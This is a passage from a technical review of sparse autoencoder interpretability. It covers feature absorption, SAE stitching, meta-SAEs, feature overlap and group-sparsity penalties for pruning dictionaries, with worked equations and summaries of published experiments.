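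Reconstruction error and decoder cosine would both change little if feature 1085 lost its S component. A cosine of 0.12 means the S component accounts for only 0.12², or 1.4%, of the squared length of the feature's direction. A copy of the feature without that component would have a cosine of 0.993 with the original, so it would pass any similarity threshold in this report despite lacking the part that matters for spelling.

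The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let $\mathbf{t}_1$ be a general concept and $\mathbf{t}_2$ a specific one, with perpendicular directions, and suppose $\mathbf{t}_2$ occurs only when $\mathbf{t}_1$ does. In a proof that Chanin and colleagues give, a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $\mathbf{t}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{t}_2$ | $\mathbf{t}_1$ |
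| Specific feature | $\mathbf{t}_2$ | $\mathbf{t}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{t}_1$ |

On the input $\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2$, the general feature fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. If training holds decoder directions at length one, the specific feature has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, so the L1 norm falls only to about 1.41. This still favours absorption.

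The effect of a deletion on the input $\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2$ changes completely:

| Feature deleted | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Loses $\mathbf{t}_2$, squared error 1 | Loses both concepts, squared error 2 |
| General | Loses $\mathbf{t}_1$, squared error 1 | Loses nothing |

With full absorption, the general feature stays inactive after the specific one is deleted, because its encoder row still cancels on this input. Retraining only the decoder and the activation scales, as Ge and colleagues did after pruning, can't fix this, because scaling an activation of zero still gives zero. The encoder has to change too. The last row matters to anyone who deletes a feature to remove a concept from a model, because deleting the "starts with S" feature would leave the S in "short" untouched.

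Absorption doesn't require such a strict hierarchy. In a small artificial model, Chanin and colleagues let the specific concept occur without the general one 5% of the time, and partial absorption still appeared. The general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on two other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature dominates the effect.

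### SAE stitching

If wider dictionaries both split old features and add new ones, shrinking one requires knowing which features are new and which are splits of old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced SAE stitching, a method for telling the two apart. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

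Adding a feature is the reverse of deleting one. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the error if the smaller SAE lacks what the feature represents, but raises it if the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, because the reconstruction then contains it twice. When Leask and colleagues added features from a 1,536-feature SAE to a 768-feature one, those whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually lowered the error, and those with a closer match tended to raise it.

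They called the first group novel features and the second group reconstruction features. Adding all 657 novel features cut the smaller SAE's mean squared error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

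The other 879 features mostly duplicated content that the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues linked features across the two SAEs when their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. This usually reduced the number of active features per input, because narrow features describe the same content more sparsely. Most swaps raised the error when made alone, but the steps that combined swaps lowered it on average. This may be because the swaps interact, or because a few large improvements outweigh many small losses.

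Stitching also suggests a practical way to merge split features. Researchers can replace a group of narrow features with their counterpart from a smaller SAE, which already has an encoder trained to detect the broader feature. But they need to check the threshold that separates new features from overlapping ones for each dictionary. It was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, so using the GPT-2 threshold on those SAEs would have counted many overlapping features as new.

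### Meta-SAEs

Some features in the larger GPT-2 SAEs had high cosine similarity to several features in a smaller one, which suggests that these features combine concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active features. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

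Pairwise tests find nothing to prune in the larger dictionary. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" never fire together, and their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the six basic directions are perpendicular. Deleting either one leaves the dictionary unable to represent that input. The redundancy is in the dictionary as a whole, so removing it requires replacing all nine features with the six basic ones, which doubles the number of active features per input.

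To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. For example, it decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into several parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E.

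The parts were fairly easy to recognise. A language model given descriptions of one feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, which is roughly as close as a match with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Replacing each feature with the sum of its parts would therefore lose almost half of that variance. The decomposition is good evidence that many features share components, but it doesn't show that the larger dictionary is unnecessary.

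### Is any dictionary size canonical?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set, since the small SAEs missed information and the large ones contained features that combined simpler ones. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the effect of size on classification with a single feature varied by dataset, while larger SAEs were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others.

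If they are right, a feature is redundant only relative to a purpose, as with the two features for L.

In the main reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover a growing list of these atoms, starting with the most common. So features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones, and a general feature that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

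They tested this on two embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. In one of the models, the general feature for words that begin with "a" did disappear and return:

| Dictionary size | Fires on "ab" words | Fires on "ap" words | Fires on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
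| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by treating learned features as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. For example, if a dictionary has room for only two features to represent the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires for pets in general. With three features, each concept can have its own.

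Dictionary size is only part of the explanation. The largest SAEs also had 128 active features per input, while the small ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. An overly strict limit on active features may therefore be the main cause of splitting.

This could reconcile the two papers. The largest GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues trained was 128 times the size of the smallest, but average L0 stayed between 35 and 44. By Peng and colleagues' account, the larger SAEs had too few active features to keep general and specific concepts apart, so they learned combinations of them. This explanation would also fit the first-letter results, where absorption was worse in sparser SAEs.

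The reply has gaps, though. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, and even then 30% of the directions had no consistent match. Peng and colleagues also used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so the experiment can't show whether those features would break down further. Training a meta-SAE on that dictionary would test this. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the internal activations of a language model, where the evidence of splitting and absorption comes from.

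Even under their theory, if a specific concept always occurs with a general one, the data determine when the two features fire but not their exact directions. The SAE can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and raise the general feature's activation to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or the firing patterns.

A related problem arises even when the directions are fixed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries allow different sets of active features to reconstruct the same inputs equally well. The choice becomes nearly unique if features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions. More precisely, for any strengths $\mathbf{z}$ on the features that are active on either of two typical inputs, the dictionary $\mathbf{D}$ must satisfy

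$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le \lVert\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$. For a pair of features with cosine $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $c$. At a cosine of 0.9, changing the strengths from (1, 1) to (2, 0) moves the reconstruction by a squared distance of only 0.2, so the data barely distinguish the two descriptions. With exact duplicates they don't distinguish them at all. In a heavily entangled dictionary, a feature's firing rate may thus reflect an arbitrary choice by the encoder, which makes it weak evidence of importance.

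### When overlap is useful

Overlap can help a network reconstruct information. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia. The vocabulary had 10,000 words and the compressed vector had far fewer entries, so the words' directions had to overlap. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is word $i$'s direction and $x_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network reconstructs it as

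$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. If words occurred independently, this interference would be noise, and the network would need the ReLU and a negative bias $b_i$ to filter it out. But real words are correlated, and the network used these correlations to reconstruct them. For example, "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often appear together. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with its context than alone.

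Deleting "December" from such a network would also weaken "Christmas", although the two words mean different things. Their features overlap because the words are associated, so the overlap isn't evidence that either feature is redundant. The months also formed a circle in the compressed space, which pairwise comparisons of features would miss.

The result is a limited guide to SAEs because these overlaps are between the network's own directions, and the network used the same weights to encode and decode. The useful overlap was also strongest when compression was tight or training penalised large weights. With less compression, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular.

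### When overlap gets in the way

Overlap causes trouble when a researcher wants to change one feature and leave the others alone. Changing feature $j$ by an amount $\delta$ moves the activation vector by $\delta\,\mathbf{d}_j$. If we read off each other feature by taking a dot product with its direction, the squared changes add up to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \ne j} (\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

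*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that this quantity helps bound how much the effect on the model's output can differ from that of a perfectly isolated change. Deletion is the case where $\delta = -f_j$.

They then tested whether less overlap helps in practice. They took an SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, trained it further with a penalty on overlapping directions, and fine-tuned the language model to work with the SAE in place. In maths word problems, they swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another man's name. The model's answer contained the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while its maths accuracy stayed about the same.

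Miller and colleagues got less clear results when they compared the text and the active features before and after each swap. Swaps changed both slightly less with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but more with two weaker penalties. Keeping accuracy unchanged is also a fairly easy test of isolation, because changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic. Since they fine-tuned the model around the SAE, the result doesn't show that concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in a model without this fine-tuning.

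No penalty can remove the overlap completely, because the dictionary has far more directions than dimensions. For pruning, a few close neighbours matter more than a little overlap with every other feature, because close neighbours create the large cross terms in the deletion formula.

Rare features may have the closest neighbours. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. They trained small transformers that had to store 12 features in four dimensions, and varied how often some features appeared in the training data. The under-represented features were more entangled than the rest, and the gap narrowed as their share of the data grew.

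Four dimensions are very few, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. If the pattern does hold, a similarity threshold would flag rare concepts as redundant more often than common ones, and the deletion formula would suggest that removing them does little harm. Before deleting a rare feature that has a close neighbour, a researcher should check what the neighbour does on the rare feature's own inputs, because an average over ordinary text will include hardly any of those inputs.

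## Can a group-sparsity penalty remove whole features?

A group-sparsity penalty can remove a whole feature if each group covers one entire feature, such as all of its weights or its activations on every input. Penalties of this kind have shrunk small image dictionaries by more than half, but nobody seems to have used one to prune a language model's SAE. These penalties tend to remove rare features first. Several methods described as group-sparse use other kinds of groups, so they can't remove whole features.

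### The penalty and its shrinkage step

Divide a set of numbers into groups, and let $\mathbf{v}_g$ be the vector of numbers in group $g$. The penalty is the sum of the groups' lengths:

$$\lambda \sum_g \lVert \mathbf{v}_g \rVert_2$$

If every group contains a single number, the group-sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty. Statisticians call the general version the group lasso and use it to choose which variables to keep in a regression.

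Let $\mathbf{u}_g$ be the values that would fit the data best without the penalty. If the groups don't interact, the penalised values minimise $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{v}_g - \mathbf{u}_g \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{v}_g \rVert$, and the solution is

$$\mathbf{v}_g = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_g \rVert}\right) \mathbf{u}_g$$

This shrinkage step multiplies every number in the group by the same factor, which is zero if the group's length $\lVert \mathbf{u}_g \rVert$ is at most $\lambda$. This is because moving the group a small distance $\epsilon$ away from zero adds $\lambda\epsilon$ to the penalty and lowers the error term by at most $\lVert \mathbf{u}_g \rVert\,\epsilon$, so the move reduces the total only if $\lVert \mathbf{u}_g \rVert$ is greater than $\lambda$.

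In an example with $\lambda = 2.5$, the group (3, 4) has length 5, so the factor is 0.5 and the group becomes (1.5, 2). The group (1, 2) has length 2.24, which is below the threshold, so both of its numbers become zero. An L1 penalty with a threshold of 1.5 would turn the two groups into (1.5, 2.5) and (0, 0.5), which leaves one nonzero number in the weaker group.

### What the group has to contain

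The same formula can delete features or leave the dictionary at full size, depending on the choice of group.

| Contents of one group | What a zero group means | Deletes a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's activations on all inputs | The feature never fires | Yes |
| One feature's decoder weights | The feature adds nothing when it fires | Yes |
| Several features' activations on one input | Those features are off on that input | No |
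| One feature's activations on a few related inputs | The feature is off on those inputs | No |

If a penalty drives a feature's activations to zero on every training input, the feature is dead, and deleting it makes the dictionary smaller. Selecting only a few blocks on each input doesn't have this effect, because an SAE that selects 20 of 4,000 blocks each time may still use all 4,000 over the whole dataset.

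### Rare features go first

Suppose a group contains one feature's activations on $N$ inputs. Without the penalty, the feature would fire at strength $a$ on a share $p$ of them. The group then has $pN$ nonzero entries and a length of $a\sqrt{pN}$, so the feature survives only if

$$a\sqrt{pN} > \lambda$$

A feature that fires ten times as strongly can therefore be a hundred times as rare and still survive. L1 applies its threshold to each activation separately, so a feature survives if $a > \lambda$, however rarely it fires.

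The table compares the two penalties on a million inputs, with $\lambda = 50$ for the group penalty and $\lambda = 0.5$ for L1. The last two columns show how strongly the feature fires under each penalty.

| Strength without a penalty | Firings | Group length | Group penalty | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 9.5 |

The squared group length is $N$ times the feature's mean squared activation, and deleting the feature raises the mean squared error by roughly that mean squared activation. So the penalty removes features in about the same order as a rule that first deletes the features whose removal adds the least error, and a feature for a hidden trigger phrase would be among the first removed.

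In practice, SAE training computes the loss on batches of a few thousand tokens, which weakens this effect. If a feature fires once in a batch, with activation $a$, its group length is $a$, the same as its L1 penalty. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the penalty per firing is therefore almost the same for a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens as for one that fires once in a million. To apply the threshold to the whole dataset, the training code would have to estimate each group's length over many batches.

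### Splitting a feature costs more

Now suppose two features take over the work of one that fires $n$ times at strength $a$. Each fires on half of the inputs, and they never fire together. The penalty on the original feature is $\lambda a\sqrt{n}$, and the penalty on the pair is

$$2\lambda a\sqrt{n/2} = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda a\sqrt{n} \approx 1.41\,\lambda a\sqrt{n}$$

The L1 penalty is $\lambda a n$ with or without the split, so it does not discourage splitting. The group penalty increases by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ when a feature splits evenly into $k$ parts, and by a factor of $\sqrt{q} + \sqrt{1-q}$ when it splits unevenly into two parts with shares $q$ and $1-q$. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and possessives fired on 316 and 57 tokens. If we ignore the seven shared tokens and assume equal strengths, the group penalty for this pair would be about 1.31 times the penalty for a single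 feature.

This extra penalty can make merging two features worthwhile even if their directions differ slightly. Suppose two features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 each fire 5,000 times at strength 1. Merging them lowers the total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6, whereas the penalty would delete them only when $\lambda$ reaches 71. Between these values, the penalty favours merging the pair but not deleting it, provided that one encoder can fire on both sets of inputs. But the penalty is the same whether a split is accidental or useful, so it would also favour merging the features for words beginning with "l" and "L" if their directions were similar enough.

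However, the group penalty, like L1, doesn't discourage exact duplicates that fire together. If two copies each fire at strength $a/2$ on all $n$ inputs, their group lengths add up to $a\sqrt{n}$, the same as for a single feature firing at strength $a$.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) applies the same idea to models that embed images and text in a shared space, such as CLIP. Ordinary SAEs trained on these embeddings often learn separate features for the same concept in images and in text. The group-sparsity penalty groups each feature's activations on an image and on its caption. If a concept has strength 1 in both, one shared feature has a penalty of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2.

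Kaushik and colleagues report more shared features and fewer dead ones, both on CLIP and on CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. They also used random masking in training, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. To argue for shared features, they prove that a dictionary split by modality can be turned into a better-aligned one. The proof adds one entry for every pair of training examples, so it doesn't support using a smaller dictionary.

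### Other ways to combine activations

Other penalties on a feature's activations have quite different effects. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a penalty on squared activations is lower when features are duplicated. A component of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty if one feature carries it, but only $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$ if two features with the same direction share it equally.

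*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) penalises each atom's largest coefficient over the whole dataset. Once an atom has a large coefficient on one input, using it up to that strength on other inputs adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore favours atoms that many inputs share, and it suppresses rare atoms even more strongly than the group penalty does. If an atom would fire $pN$ times at strength $a$, reducing all of those activations to a common strength $v$ gives a total loss of $\frac{1}{2}pN(a-v)^2 + \lambda v$. The best $v$ is zero unless $apN > \lambda$, so whether the atom survives depends on the number of firings, not on its square root as under the group penalty.

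| Penalty on a feature's activations | Condition for survival | Cost of an even split over separate inputs | Cost of two copies that fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Always survives | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 | $a > \lambda$ | 1 | 1 |
| Group length | $a\sqrt{pN} > \lambda$ | 1.41 | 1 |
| Largest activation | $apN > \lambda$ | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns give costs relative to a single feature that does the same work.

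Zhao and colleagues tested their penalty on dictionaries of 128 atoms for image patches of 64 pixels. Adding it to an L1 penalty lowered the root mean square error on new patches from 0.112 to 0.099 on one image collection and from 0.094 to 0.090 on another. They report using fewer than a tenth of the atoms, but don't make clear whether they mean across the dataset or on a typical patch. The other nine tenths could be deleted only if they went unused across the whole dataset.

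### The rescaling loophole

A penalty on weights has to cover both the encoder and the decoder. If it covers only the length of each decoder direction, training can shrink that direction and enlarge the encoder row and bias in proportion. The penalty then falls towards zero, but the feature's contribution to the reconstruction stays the same. A penalty on encoder weights alone has the same problem in reverse, and so does a penalty on activations if decoder directions can grow.

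Holding every decoder direction at length one fixes the problem for penalties on activations or encoder weights, but it makes a penalty on decoder lengths useless because none of the lengths can reach zero.

Penalising the encoder and decoder together avoids the loophole without fixing any lengths. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for blocks of several features, using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) of the decoder block times the encoder block. For a block with a single feature, their penalty reduces to

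$$\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert = \min_{c > 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert c\,\mathbf{w}_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i / c \rVert^2 \right)$$

The left side doesn't change when the encoder row grows and the decoder direction shrinks by the same factor. The right side is weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, at the scale that minimizes it. Weight decay on both the encoder and decoder of an SAE therefore acts as a group-sparsity penalty on whole features, as long as training doesn't fix the decoder lengths.

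A penalty on weights also disadvantages rare features, because the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, but the amount of error the feature removes does.

### GSCAD

The clearest demonstration of pruning during training comes from classical dictionary learning. Qu and Wang (2018), in *Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning*, start with too many atoms and let a penalty called GSCAD remove the surplus. For an atom $\mathbf{d}_j$ with entries $d_{jk}$, it is

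$$\Psi(\mathbf{d}_j) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_k \psi(d_{jk})\Big)$$

The function $\psi$ grows like L1 for small entries and levels off for large ones, so the penalty doesn't keep shrinking an atom's large entries. Because of the logarithm, how strongly the penalty shrinks each entry also depends on the atom's other entries. Once some entries are large, the penalty shrinks the small ones less, so they can stay nonzero. If all the entries are small, the penalty can push the whole atom to zero.

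The algorithm alternates between finding coefficients with an L1 penalty and updating the atoms with GSCAD, and after each update it deletes any atom that has become zero. The L1 penalty prevents the algorithm from lowering the GSCAD penalty simply by rescaling, because smaller atoms would require larger coefficients. Qu and Wang also drop one of any two atoms with a correlation above 0.95. They found that this speeds up training but has little effect on the results, so the GSCAD penalty evidently does most of the pruning.

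The first test used noisy signals generated from 10 known atoms, with three atoms per signal. GSCAD started with 10, 15, 20 or 50 atoms and ended with an average of 9.97 to 10.36 in every setting, over 100 runs each. The starting size hardly mattered as long as it wasn't too small, since GSCAD, unlike Schnass's adaptive method, can't add atoms.

The results on photographs depended much more on noise. Qu and Wang started with 256 atoms for 64-pixel patches and used the learned dictionary to remove noise from five test images. The table gives the number of atoms left.

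| Standard deviation of the noise (pixel values 0 to 255) | Four of the images | Fingerprint image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86–125 | 178 |
| 10 | 80–94 | 195 |
| 20 | 120–153 | 224 |
| 50 | 247–250 | 246 |

At the lowest noise level, GSCAD cleaned the images slightly better on average than K-SVD, which kept all 256 atoms. At the highest noise level, it removed almost no atoms and did worse than K-SVD on at least three of the images. Qu and Wang suggest that noisy images need a larger starting dictionary. Alternatively, noise may prevent useless atoms from being removed, because $\psi$ levels off, which limits the penalty on an atom but not the amount of noise it can fit. Qu and Wang used the same penalty strength at every noise level, so a stronger penalty might also have pruned the dictionaries learned from noisier images.

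This is relevant to SAEs because their reconstruction error also contains structure that no useful feature explains. The penalty may fail to remove a surplus feature that can fit some of that structure.

### SOSAE

Modi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *SOSAE*, remove whole units without defining groups. They number the units of an autoencoder and make the L1 penalty rise with position:

$$\sum_{k} (1 + \alpha)^k\, \lvert h_k \rvert$$

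Here $h_k$ is the activation of unit $k$. The penalty on a given activation is larger for later units, so training moves useful information into the earlier units and leaves the last ones at zero. One can then remove them. This penalty is related to group sparsity because the weight on each unit is the same for every input, so training can set a unit to zero across the whole dataset.

Over a dataset, the penalty is the sum of each unit's total activation times its positional weight. It is lowest when the units with the most total activation come first. Units that fire rarely or weakly therefore come last, so this method too is likely to remove rare features first.

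Modi and colleagues tested a group-sparsity penalty on four image collections, using the learned codes to classify the images. On each collection, the best alternative they tested kept every unit.

| Images | Units at the start | Units left | Accuracy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 400 | 94 | 97.58% | 97.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 208 | 46.79% | 46.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 256 | 24.05% | 22.66% |
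| Tiny ImageNet | 1,024 | 239 | 8.46% | 8.37% |

For MNIST, they also searched for the best size by training 784 autoencoders of different sizes. The best one had 88 units, close to SOSAE's 94, but the search used about 130 times as much computation.

These are good results for choosing the size of a small code, but we can learn little from them about SAE dictionaries. Even the starting code had fewer units than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, whereas an SAE has many more units than its input has entries. The accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is also so low that the test could miss a serious loss of information. The exponential weights would need care in a large dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the penalty weight on the last of 400 units is about 1.5 times the weight on the first, but with 16,384 units it is about 13 million times the weight on the first.

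### Selecting blocks of features

In *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) use the shrinkage step as an activation function, which they call a group ReLU. Their encoder computes a vector for each block of features and sets the whole vector to zero if its length is below $\lambda$.

They prove that the encoder finds the right blocks if $\lambda$ lies in a certain range. Suppose at most $\gamma$ blocks are active on an input, with lengths between $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$. Let $\mu_B$ measure the overlap between different blocks' directions, and let $\delta$ be the error in the learned directions. The range is

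$$\gamma B_{\max}(\mu_B + \delta) \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; B_{\min}(1-\delta) - \gamma B_{\max}(\mu_B + \delta)$$

The lower limit keeps out blocks that respond only because they overlap with active ones, and the upper limit lets the active blocks through. With three active blocks, lengths between 4 and 5, and $\mu_B = \delta = 0.05$, any $\lambda$ from 1.5 to 2.3 works. Entanglement limits block selection, as it does deletion. If $\mu_B$ rises to 0.1, the lower limit becomes 2.25 and the upper limit 1.55, so the proof no longer guarantees that any threshold works.

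Theodosis and colleagues also prove that training brings the dictionary close to the true one if the dictionary starts nearby and the data consist of equally common blocks of known size. On MNIST, they trained an autoencoder with 10 blocks of 16 features. Clustering the images by their codes with a standard method recovered the correct digit 74.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The experiment shows that blocks can organise features, but it doesn't test pruning because the number of blocks was fixed at 10.

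### SASA

Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, uses blocks in language-model SAEs, motivated by evidence that some concepts occupy several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months of the year form a ring. If only one ordinary SAE feature may fire at a time, it takes 32 features to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius. A block whose two coordinates can be negative reconstructs the circle exactly.

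L1 makes this fragmentation worse. A point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular features, has an L1 penalty of $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$. A third feature that points at it would reduce the penalty to 1, even though the original two can already reconstruct the point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable L1 loss. A group penalty on the two coordinates is 1 for every point at distance 1, which removes the incentive to add a third feature.

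SASA does not penalize group lengths. It keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest vectors on each input, much as TopK keeps the largest activations. On GPT-2 Small, it used 4,096 blocks of six features, with 20 blocks active per token. Dalili and Mahdavi compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that also had 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active features per token. The last column gives the best result among the three.

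| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in concept families, such as weekdays (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member, such as Tuesday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Language-model performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Blocks reduced absorption a lot, but reconstruction and ease of description got somewhat worse. Block size seems to matter, since cutting it from six features to two raised family absorption to 43.4%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because SASA trained on normalised activations with a gradual rise in the learning rate and the ordinary SAEs did not.

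A block may also be a better unit to delete than a single feature if a concept has several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, removing everything along the directions of one month-related block lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% in places where one was expected. Removing comparison blocks changed it by less than 2 percentage points. The remaining 40.9% suggests that the model also stores information about months elsewhere.

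The nuclear-norm penalty is the part of SASA closest to pruning, because it can remove unneeded dimensions within a block. In a test on artificial data, it lowered the average effective rank of blocks that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. The penalty reduced the right blocks, but they still used about four dimensions to represent a one-dimensional feature.

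### Group and exclusive sparsity

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, combine group sparsity with a penalty that makes regions of an image compete for each feature. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They grouped related patches of each image into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches.

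Let $s_j^g$ be the length of the vector of feature $j$'s activations over the patches in region $g$. Leaving out constants, the two penalties are

$$\text{group:}\quad \sum_g \sum_j s_j^g \qquad\qquad \text{exclusive:}\quad \sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2$$

Liao and colleagues count each activation as 0 or 1 in these penalties, so the penalties depend on where a feature fires and not on how strongly. Suppose a feature fires on four patches. If all four are in one region, $s_j^g$ is 2 for that region, so the group penalty is 2 and the exclusive penalty is 4. If they are in four different regions, the penalties are 4 and 16. Both penalties are lower when the feature stays within one region, and the difference is larger for the exclusive penalty.

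The number of active features per input fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, and the SAEs still reconstructed more than 99% of the variance. In one layer, the overlap between each feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is a perfect match). This improvement is weaker evidence than it appears because the same procedure produced the regions used for scoring and for training.

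Exclusive sparsity seems to account for the improvement. In a separate comparison, the overlap score was 0.524 with neither penalty, 0.568 with exclusive sparsity alone and 0.522 with group sparsity alone. Group sparsity mainly made patches in the same region activate the same features.

Liao and colleagues also report that features active on both images and text had more consistent meanings across the two. In layer 15, the share of these features with consistent meanings rose from 32.2% to 34.8%, but the share of features active on both fell from 68.1% to 40.4%. Multiplying the two shares shows that features with consistent meanings across images and text fell from about 22% to 14% of all features with a clear meaning. This percentage also fell in two of the other three layers.

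Neither penalty can delete a feature, because a feature that is inactive in one region can still fire in another image. Liao and colleagues don't report how many features became unused over the whole dataset.

### Obstacles to pruning language-model SAEs

Only two of the group-sparse methods here, SASA and the one for Qwen2.5-VL, worked on a language model's internal activations, and both kept the dictionary at full size. SASA retrains inactive coordinates with an auxiliary loss similar to AuxK instead of removing them. The methods that did remove units, GSCAD and SOSAE, worked on images and used at most about a thousand units.

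AuxK would counteract a pruning penalty by treating the features it silenced as dead and training them to fire again. A researcher would have to turn AuxK off or delete features soon after they stop firing, as Qu and Wang do with atoms. Turning AuxK off early in training could let useful features die for reasons unrelated to the penalty, such as a large mean activation. It would be safer to train the SAE normally first and add the penalty in a second stage.

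Even then, the penalty would need to outperform the simple method of deleting the features with the smallest mean squared activation and retraining the rest. Both methods remove weak and rare features first. The penalty's main potential advantage is that it also penalizes split features more heavily, so training could merge some of them before anything is deleted.

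## Can duplicates be prevented during training?

Penalising similar decoder directions during training can remove almost all duplicates, usually with little loss of reconstruction quality. However, ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs may have few duplicates to remove, since one comparison found almost none in them. The evidence that these penalties reduce feature absorption is stronger.

### OrtSAE

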